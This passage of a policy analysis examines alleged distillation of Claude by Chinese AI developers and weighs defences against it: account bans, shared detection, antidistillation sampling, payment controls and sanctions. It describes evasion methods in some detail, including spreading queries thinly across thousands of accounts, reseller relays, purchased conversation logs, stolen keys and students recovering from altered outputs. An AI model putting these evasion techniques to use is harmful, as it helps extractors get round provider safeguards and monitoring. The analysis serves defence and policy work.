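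Most of the increase comes from Alibaba, which Anthropic had not accused before. Alibaba may have started in May or been active earlier without Anthropic noticing. The September figures also cover a different period. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the two disclosures may count some of the same exchanges. Within that period, DeepSeek's count covers two weeks, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), while Alibaba's covers about three months.

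Anthropic may also have become better at detecting extraction. If it caught a tenth of all extraction in February and nine-tenths in September, the true totals would be 160 million and 222 million, a rise of 39%. These detection rates are hypothetical, and nobody outside Anthropic can estimate the real ones.

Some campaigns are also easier to detect than others. Exame reports that Alibaba's accounts all used one fixed prompt to draw out Claude's reasoning, which allowed Anthropic to tie them to a single effort. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 850 per account. Moonshot spread its activity more thinly, relaying almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period. That is fewer than six per account per day, which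 is what a normal user might send. Counts that depend on detection will therefore overrepresent careless distillers.

The September counts also include questions from the developers' own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' live questions to Claude, returned Claude's answers to the customers and kept the answers as training data. A developer that does this gets real tasks to train on and a better product in the meantime. But its exchange count rises with the number of its customers, even if it learns little from most of the conversations.

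Comparing only Moonshot and DeepSeek avoids the problem of the newly accused companies. Their combined count rose about tenfold, from 3.6 million to 35 million. Despite the other uncertainties, this makes it hard to argue that the bans Anthropic announced in February kept the two companies away from Claude. The figures stop in August, so they don't cover the autumn safeguards.

### Main reason or one factor

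How much a developer loses when distillation becomes harder depends on how much it was gaining from it. Reuters' sources disagree about the size of that gain. A US official called distillation the main reason for China's progress, and the NSA, CISA and FBI similarly call it the "core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Two other people called it only one factor and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design, as NDTV reported.

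The two descriptions are compatible. If distillation accounted for 40% of the narrowing and no other cause accounted for more than 20%, it would be both the main reason and one factor among several. The important disagreement is over distillation's share, and neither side has given a percentage. The Institute for Progress's estimate of one half doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it may include other causes.

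Moonshot denies that Kimi K3 owes its gains to distillation. It told Chinese media that they came from changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA. Architecture could explain much of the improvement even if Moonshot also trained on Claude's answers from the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic counted. Researchers can examine an open-weight model's architecture but can't read its training data from the weights. When Moonshot issued its denial in July, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, considered it too soon to judge whether Moonshot had used his company's models as teachers.

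Anthropic and Chinese developers both have an interest in how large a role distillation appears to play. Anthropic supports chip controls and argues that China's progress doesn't prove they have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. This argument is stronger if distillation played a large role. Chinese developers have legal reasons to play it down. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) quotes a July warning from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that firms whose distillation amounts to intellectual-property theft could face sanctions or a place on the Entity List, which restricts access to American goods.

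The companies' behaviour is better evidence than their statements. If the allegations are right, Moonshot and DeepSeek returned to Claude on a much larger scale after Anthropic publicly named them. They probably wouldn't have done so if the answers were of little use, but access through resellers is so cheap that even a modest benefit would justify it. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude for general AI research, including work on model architecture, so part of the benefit came from having a capable research assistant rather than from copying answers.

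Legal risk may be reducing distillation alongside the technical safeguards. According to one person familiar with the discussions, Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of training data. A developer deterred by the fear of sanctions would avoid distilling any provider's models, while one blocked by Anthropic's classifier can try Google's.

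### How much data a student needs

Published experiments suggest that the quality of the answers often matters more than the number. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, collected 59,000 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning and an answer for each. They trained Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 of these examples, selected for quality, difficulty and variety. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips.

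They tested the results on a mathematics competition with 30 questions:

| Training data | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 27% |
| 1,000 examples chosen at random | 37% |
| 1,000 selected examples | 50% |
| All 59,000 examples | 53% |

The last two rows differ by a single question, so a provider that cut this developer's data by 98% would have had almost no effect if the developer had kept the right 1,000 examples. But the developer chose those examples partly by the length of Gemini's reasoning, so it needed far more than 1,000 queries to find them.

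The result also suggests that OpenAI's 16,000 extraction attempts could matter, even though they are far fewer than Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. If even a tenth of the attempts had succeeded on well-chosen questions, the operators would have had more examples than the *s1* model needed.

Larger training sets do help in other settings. For *OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples. The model's scores improved as the training set grew. The *s1* student had more than four times as many parameters and may already have had most of the knowledge it needed, so that a few good examples were enough to bring it out. Reducing the number of examples will do more harm to a student that has more to learn.

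Guha and colleagues also found that QwQ-32B, a fairly small Alibaba model, was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the reasoning tests they cared about. A developer that loses access to the strongest model may therefore lose little by switching to the second strongest, and might even gain. Both teachers were open-weight models, so a provider's ban couldn't have prevented either experiment.

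Older teacher models can also be good enough for some tasks. In February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write plans for AI agents that work together on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model. For a project like this, a provider gains little by protecting its newest model while older ones remain available.

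All of these student models were far behind the best models of their time. A flagship such as GLM-5.5 has few models left to learn from, and the most valuable skills, such as completing long programming tasks, are harder to learn from short answers. The experiments are good evidence that cutting volume won't stop a university team or a small company, but weaker evidence about Moonshot, which showed by its actions last summer that it wanted Claude in particular and may now be finding that Gemini is not an equal substitute.

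### Whether the gap has widened

If the crackdown has reduced total transfer, Chinese models should eventually fall further behind American models. Researchers often express this gap as a lag. If a Chinese model released today matches the best American model of six months ago, the lag is six months.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several estimates from the autumn. In September, Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind the leaders. Epoch AI put the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 at six to seven months. The article also mentions a nine-month gap, but only as a projection of what might happen if the restrictions work.

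These numbers don't form a trend, because Mozilla compared all open-weight models with the leaders, while Epoch AI compared two models. Both were already out when Anthropic announced its safeguards in October, so the gap between them can't reflect the safeguards' effect.

A lag also rises and falls with release dates. Suppose Chinese developers release a flagship every six months, and each one matches an American model that is five months old. The lag is five months on the day of release and grows to almost 11 months just before the next release, because the best Chinese model is still the same one. Measurements in the first and fifth months would show a gap that had nearly doubled, though neither side had changed its pace. If GLM-5.5 is four months late, the lag will grow by four months for that reason alone and may shrink again when the model appears.

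In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Artificial Analysis had recently added tests that were less favourable to Chinese models, and American companies had just released much better models. Either change could widen the gap without Chinese developers slowing down.

The order of releases is also ambiguous evidence. If Kyle Chan is right that safeguards against distillation slow smaller updates first, GLM-5.4 should have been delayed before the flagship was. Yet Z.AI released it on 23 November, while the flagship was delayed. Z.AI credits the update's performance to a new design. It might also have trained the model on answers it had collected before the safeguards, in which case the effect would show up only in the next update.

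People in the industry feel the pressure. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combination of the safeguards and the November chip rule a short-term "total lockdown". The rule took effect five weeks after Anthropic announced its results, so from now on any slowdown could come from either the safeguards or the rule. The cleanest evidence about distillation would come from developers that have lost access to Claude's reasoning but rent little computing power abroad.

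### Stolen weights, former staff and free downloads

A provider can't tell from its records what a developer obtains without querying its models. Weight theft would make the autumn safeguards irrelevant, because the thief could run the model privately and read all of its reasoning. The difficulty is getting past the provider's security. A thief would also need many chips to run the model, and would have to break in again when the provider released a better one. The size of the file isn't much of an obstacle, since a model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 3 terabytes, less than half of what users in China and Hong Kong received through 304 relays in eight days.

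Stealing access to a model is an easier crime. Anthropic describes a group of extortionists who took AI access keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The group wasn't training a model, but a laboratory that wanted to train one could buy stolen keys. Its queries would then appear under a real customer's name, so a count of fraudulent accounts might miss them.

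Staff can carry knowledge that isn't in any model's answers. In the best-known prosecution, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres. They would help a company build its own computing system rather than copy a particular model, so acquiring knowledge through staff complements distillation more than it replaces it. Prosecutors also need evidence such as copied files, which they won't have if an engineer lawfully changes employer.

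Open-weight models are the substitute that enforcement affects least. A developer can download one and collect as many answers as its own chips allow, including the model's full reasoning. The Chinese companies that allegedly distil American models also release many open-weight models of their own, so capabilities that one company extracts can spread to the others. Anthropic says that Z.AI drew on leading American models for the cyber skills of GLM-5.3. A US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, and any developer can now distil it.

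This affects how to interpret a fall of 90 to 99%. Suppose seven laboratories try to distil a closed model. Safeguards stop six of them completely, but the seventh succeeds and publishes its weights. Direct extraction has fallen by about six-sevenths, but the other six laboratories can distil the seventh's model a few months later. They have mainly lost time, plus whatever the copy did not learn from the original.

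## What this implies for governing model extraction

No current instrument is likely to stop model extraction, but some would reduce it rather than just shift it to other routes. Bans and identity checks are much more effective when a provider acts within hours and shares what it finds. Altering outputs has worked less well in later tests than in the first one. Sanctions could deter a developer from distilling any provider's models, but the United States has hardly used them for this purpose.

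### Bans and identity checks

When a provider bans an account, the distiller has to pay for another. An identity check makes each replacement more expensive, but not by much. One online shop charged $20 to verify a Claude account. Alibaba allegedly made its 151 million exchanges through about 5,000 accounts. At $20 each, verifying them all would have cost about $100,000, or less than a tenth of a cent per exchange.

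Faster bans would make the same check far more expensive to get past. Alibaba had about 3,500 accounts open at its peak. If Anthropic had closed every account within a day, keeping that many open from May to July would have taken 322,000 verifications and cost $6.4 million. The price of each verification would probably have risen too, because brokers would have needed many more people to lend their identities.

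Bans push distillers towards other providers and resellers, but a developer can also switch to another model from the same provider. Z.AI made more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through 273 fraudulent accounts over 17 days in June and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's September report. Z.AI first targeted Claude Fable's cyber skills, then moved to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, after Anthropic tightened Fable's safeguards. The safeguards protected the more valuable skill but did not stop Z.AI from querying Claude.

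SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly bought records of Claude conversations from data vendors. Account bans don't affect this channel unless they also cut off the people whose conversations the vendors sell.

Enforcement also burdens legitimate users. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used these routes most often. Rules based on nationality or ownership exclude even more people who have never distilled a model. Rules based on behaviour would exclude fewer, but a developer can evade them by spreading its requests over more accounts.

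### Shared detection

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators compare activity, because distillers divide their requests so that no single company sees the whole campaign. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists warning signs, including round-the-clock use without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and accounts that act in coordination. The companies could share network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns.

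OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share such information by April 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Experience with offshore banking suggests that wider coverage would help, since tax evaders moved deposits to havens without a treaty but found it harder to avoid automatic reporting. The weak points would be providers that didn't take part, open-weight models and purchased conversations.

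Sharing bans between providers can reduce mistakes or spread them. Suppose a provider has 50 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags one in 1,000 legitimate accounts. The detector would flag 9,000 distiller accounts and about 50,000 legitimate ones. If every other provider copied the resulting bans, the legitimate users would lose access everywhere.

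If the providers instead act only when two of them independently flag the same user, the number of innocent users they act against falls to about 50, while the detectors still catch 8,100 distillers who use both services. Real errors would not be fully independent, because a programmer who runs long automated jobs through a relay, for example, looks suspicious to every provider.

Antitrust law limits how far competitors can coordinate. Exchanging technical warning signs is easier to defend than agreeing to refuse the same customers or to charge the same price for blocked queries. Providers can reduce their antitrust risk by sharing evidence but deciding separately how to act on it.

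Privacy is another limit, because prompts can contain medical details, company code or passwords. Even a network address can identify a person. Providers could share patterns without the prompts, delete them after a fixed period and give users a way to appeal.

Current detection may also be too slow. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) think that systems looking for patterns across many queries probably find most campaigns only in hindsight. They recommend developing real-time versions, which could also detect developers using a closed model to grade their own model's answers.

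### Altered outputs

A provider can also try to make its answers less useful for training. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this while keeping the answers useful to readers. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a set of candidates according to their probabilities. Antidistillation sampling changes those probabilities to favour tokens that would harm a model trained on them.

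The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in, or proxy. It makes a second copy of the proxy and adjusts the copy's weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task. If the worse copy is more likely than the original to produce a token, training on that token should push a student in the same bad direction. The teacher gives each candidate token x the score

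S(x) = log p_teacher(x)/τ + λ × [log p_worse(x) − log p_proxy(x)]/ε

and chooses tokens with probabilities proportional to exp(S). Here τ controls randomness, ε is the size of the adjustment to the proxy, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher writes normally.

For example, a teacher model might choose between two correct wordings with probabilities of 60% and 40%, where the less likely wording is worse for training students. Adding a bonus of 0.5 to that wording's logit raises its probability to about 52%. A reader would hardly notice one such change, but a student model would learn from thousands of them.

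Savani and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. The teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, while students trained on its answers did worse than before training. Making the teacher more random harmed students that much only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) later tested the defence against more persistent distillers in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* They describe the original result as a loss of about 40% for the student in return for a 20% loss for the teacher. In their tests, students recovered much of the lost accuracy when the distiller cleaned up the data. With at least twice as many queries as questions, they recovered almost all of it at the three weakest settings.

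Javaheri and colleagues continued training the student with reinforcement learning, as a serious developer probably would. When the defence reduced the teacher's performance by 10% or 30%, the student ended up almost as good as one trained on unaltered answers. The student remained clearly worse only when the defence reduced the teacher's performance by 86%, which made it a bad teacher. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service.

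Both teams used small models and mathematics problems, so the defence could work differently on a flagship model learning to program. But Javaheri and colleagues argue that hiding a model's reasoning achieves little if the visible summary still conveys its main steps. If that holds for large models, the 90–99% fall in extracted reasoning that Anthropic reported overstates the loss of capability.

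The American agencies suggest altering answers only for suspected distillers. Providers could limit the depth of reasoning, vary the style or quietly switch the user to a weaker model. This spares most customers, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without being told. The agencies do recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes.

Safeguards limited to a dangerous subject are easier to justify. Anthropic's restrictions on Fable's answers about cybersecurity reportedly foiled an attempt to copy the model's skills in that area. They also inconvenience people who defend computer systems, but leave the model's other uses intact.

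Libon and colleagues warn that an overrated defence can be worse than none, because companies and policymakers may stop looking for a better one.

### Resellers and payments

Closing a reseller's servers would probably work only briefly, like most takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services. Good accounts and reliable payments are harder to replace than servers. In its February investigation, Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods. A card company might notice the same cards or shell companies paying for accounts at several providers, even if each provider sees only a few of those accounts.

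Cutting off a reseller's payments to American providers should reduce extraction more than cutting off customers' payments to the reseller. When PayPal cut off one large DDoS-for-hire service, few of its customers switched to Bitcoin. Many customers of AI resellers might also give up if they lost their usual way to pay, but they would mostly be programmers, whereas a laboratory can assign staff to arrange another payment. Customers' payments may also pass through companies outside American control.

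Larger developers may not need a public reseller. According to unwire.hk, MiniMax ran a proxy network through an undisclosed shell company. Providers could require business customers to name their owners, but tax authorities have struggled to identify the owners of companies that hold offshore wealth. Such checks would also burden small companies and lawful services that connect customers to several models.

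Another approach is to damage trust in the resale market. Police did this by impersonating the administrators of Hansa, but a similar operation against an AI reseller would expose the prompts of many ordinary users. A less intrusive option is to test resellers regularly and publish the names of those that substitute weaker models. This would warn customers, although it could also help a laboratory find the honest sellers.

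### Sanctions and legislation

Companies need a licence to export goods, software and technology covered by American export rules to foreign organisations on the Entity List. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the list. If they continued to distil American models, the president could use emergency powers to stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training. Proxy operators and the engineers involved could also face sanctions. The last step would be to freeze the laboratories' assets and threaten foreign companies that help them.

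Unlike technical defences, sanctions can discourage distillation of every provider's models at once. They could also work through intermediaries, as when Indian sales of certain electronic parts to Russia collapsed after a warning to banks. But companies on a sanctions list can get around them by creating new subsidiaries, sometimes within weeks, and by obtaining computing power through intermediaries or overseas data centres.

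The Commerce Department put Z.AI on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The listing didn't stop Z.AI from reaching that level, but it may have slowed the company down. Because the listing wasn't a punishment for distillation, it is weak evidence of how developers would respond to such a punishment.

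Sanctions could disrupt companies and governments that use Chinese models, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Prosecution is another option, but courts haven't settled whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, and American prosecutors can rarely bring people in China to trial.

Representative Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and to consider sanctions. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, gives the bill's number as H.R. 8283 and was still urging the government to pass it in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a separate bill that would have NIST, the US standards institute, work with industry to define distillation attacks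 and write voluntary standards against them.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| White House memorandum | Issued in April |
| Security agencies' advisory | Published in September, makes recommendations |
| Entity List action over distillation | None by mid-October |
| H.R. 8283 | Supporters still seeking passage in mid-November |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced on 22 October and sent to a House committee |
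| November chip rule | In force, but restricts computing power rather than distillation |

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the executive branch had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. Diplomacy had also achieved little. American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* in The Straits Times. The regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

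### The case for accepting partial displacement

Supporters of restrictions can accept that most demand will move and still argue that delay is valuable. According to the House committee, Z.AI's model reached the level of Mythos Preview about five months after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release. If restrictions had added two months to that gap, software companies would have had 40% longer to fix weaknesses before anyone could download a comparable model.

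Higher costs may also lead smaller developers to stop distilling models, even if the largest continue. Developers that continue have less money for their own research. According to Just Security, developers currently expect large benefits from distillation and almost no penalty.

The methamphetamine shortage of 1995 supports this argument, because it reduced hospital admissions for months even though the market later almost recovered. For AI models, the evidence of delay so far consists mainly of anonymous accounts of slower work at Z.AI and Moonshot. A delay also helps only if people use the time. If one unaffected developer releases an equally capable open-weight model, or software companies leave known weaknesses unfixed, a two-month delay achieves little.

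### The case against broad restrictions

Opponents of a ban can point out that most of the resale market's visible customers are programmers. A ban can move these programmers from a provider that protects their conversations to a reseller that may sell those conversations. If the reseller sells them to laboratories, the restrictions end up supplying the laboratories with training data.

Relaying conversations can also expose secrets. LBC's *Anthropic disrupted 'malicious use' of AI for cyberattacks* reports that some of the customer conversations that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude contained sensitive information. According to unwire.hk, it included working login credentials for an organisation linked to Russia's defence ministry. The customers of these Chinese services may not have known that another company would receive their messages.

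There is strong evidence that ordinary users bear much of the burden of restrictions, but weaker evidence that restrictions created the resale market, since resellers charge so little that many customers would use them even without restrictions. Some customers, however, pay resellers close to the official subscription price. If providers let them buy directly, resellers would have fewer conversations to collect.

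Opponents also argue that restrictions push China to become self-reliant. This would be a drawback even if capability transfer fell to zero, because a developer might become just as capable without copying American models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical for determining whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

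That argument is more convincing for chips than for distillation. A developer that loses access to chips has a reason to fund a domestic supplier, whereas Moonshot reportedly responded to stronger safeguards by distilling other American models. China was also already promoting domestic chips. The Soviet Union's gap in microelectronics narrowed when it had access to Western equipment and designs, so continued access doesn't reliably keep a rival dependent and behind.

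On balance, partial displacement is a poor reason to abandon measures against large-scale extraction. It is a stronger argument against excluding everyone in a country, which does large, visible harm to users for an unknown reduction in transfer. Providers could let verified individuals buy ordinary amounts of access while acting quickly against coordinated bulk use. Some laboratories would exploit this, so the limits on each account would have to be low enough to make collecting data across thousands of accounts expensive.

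A policy meant to reduce dependence on Chinese models could also make distillation easier. The House committee recommends building an American alternative to China's cheap open-weight models. If its weights are public, any developer can use it as a teacher. The alternative may still be worth building, but only if it helps American customers more than a free teacher helps their competitors.

### When displacement does more harm

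Some substitutes are worse than distillation, as heroin was worse than OxyContin. Stolen weights are the clearest example. A thief can remove the safeguards and give the model to others, and the developer can't see how anyone uses it.

Tighter restrictions backfire in expected capability transfer if

Δp × W > L

where L is the transfer that restrictions prevent, W is the value of stolen weights, and Δp is the increase in the chance of a successful theft. If restrictions prevent 60 units of transfer and a stolen model is worth 1,000, the break-even increase is 6 percentage points. If the theft also enables serious cyberattacks, W should include that harm, and a smaller increase would be enough.

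No public evidence shows that a developer has turned to stealing weights because distillation became harder. Theft requires different skills and carries a greater risk of prosecution or retaliation. A state intelligence service may be less deterred, however, so providers should secure their weights before they make distillation much harder.

Extractors who switch to purchased conversations or stolen access keys can also do more harm than the original activity did. These channels transfer less than stolen weights, but they expose other people's data and make extraction harder to detect. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training a model because Anthropic could see its queries. If MiniMax had bought the same answers from a vendor, Anthropic might have learned of it only after the model was released.

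### A plan for measuring the effect

Providers should record activity in several channels for at least three months before a new restriction begins. They should also decide in advance which results would count as displacement, since otherwise almost any later change could be used to argue that it did or didn't occur.

| Indicator | Baseline | Sign of displacement | Sign of reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
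| Resale price | Weekly cost of a correct answer on a fixed test | Price rises but volume recovers | Price rises and volume stays down |
| Traffic at other providers | Suspicious queries, counted the same way everywhere | Rises above its expected trend | Stays level or falls |
| Time between releases | Usual interval and announced dates | Little change | Lengthens most for developers that relied on the closed channel |
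| Capability gap | Private tests of targeted and other skills | Little change | Widens mainly in targeted skills |
| Theft of weights or keys | Serious attempts each month | Rises | Doesn't rise |

The resale price has to be adjusted for quality. If a reseller charges the same amount but the share of correct answers falls from 80% to 40%, the price of a correct answer doubles. Similarly, detected thefts could fall because thieves have become harder to catch.

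Providers can use the traffic figures to estimate the diversion ratio. For example, suspicious queries at provider A might fall from 10 million to 2 million a week after a restriction, while those at provider B rise from 3 million to 8 million and comparable ordinary use grows by 20% at both. Without the restriction, A might have had 12 million suspicious queries and B 3.6 million. A has lost 10 million and B has gained 4.4 million, a diversion ratio of 0.44. If B's answers are 80% as useful, distillers have recovered about 35% of the lost value through B.

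Providers could improve on this by introducing a restriction in stages. A provider that had identified 300 relays might block half of them at random and the rest a month later. But customers of the blocked relays could move to the others, which would make the restriction look more effective than it was, as displaced crime could have done in Bogotá. The provider should therefore randomise whole groups of relays that share customers and account suppliers, and track total extraction as well as the difference between the blocked and unblocked groups. Leaving some relays open for a month would allow more extraction, so this design suits restrictions whose value is uncertain.

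The best way to measure the effect on capability is to compare developers that depended heavily on the closed channel with those that didn't. Because there are so few developers, researchers should also compare different skills within each developer's models. If a safeguard protects only a model's programming ability, developers that relied on the channel should fall further behind in programming than in skills their models can still learn elsewhere. This comparison would also help separate the safeguard's effect from that of new chip restrictions, which should affect many skills at once.

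An independent body should combine the records, because providers have a commercial interest in showing that their defences work. Providers could give this body weekly totals without handing over prompts. A shared definition of distillation, such as the one NIST would help to write, would make those totals comparable.

The body could publish results after three, six and twelve months. As a starting rule, it could report that a restriction had mostly displaced capability transfer if other channels had restored more than half of the lost value after six months. It could report a reduction if they had restored less than a fifth and the gap in targeted skills had widened. If the traffic and the capability tests gave conflicting results, the most likely explanation would be an unmeasured channel, and the body would next look for it.
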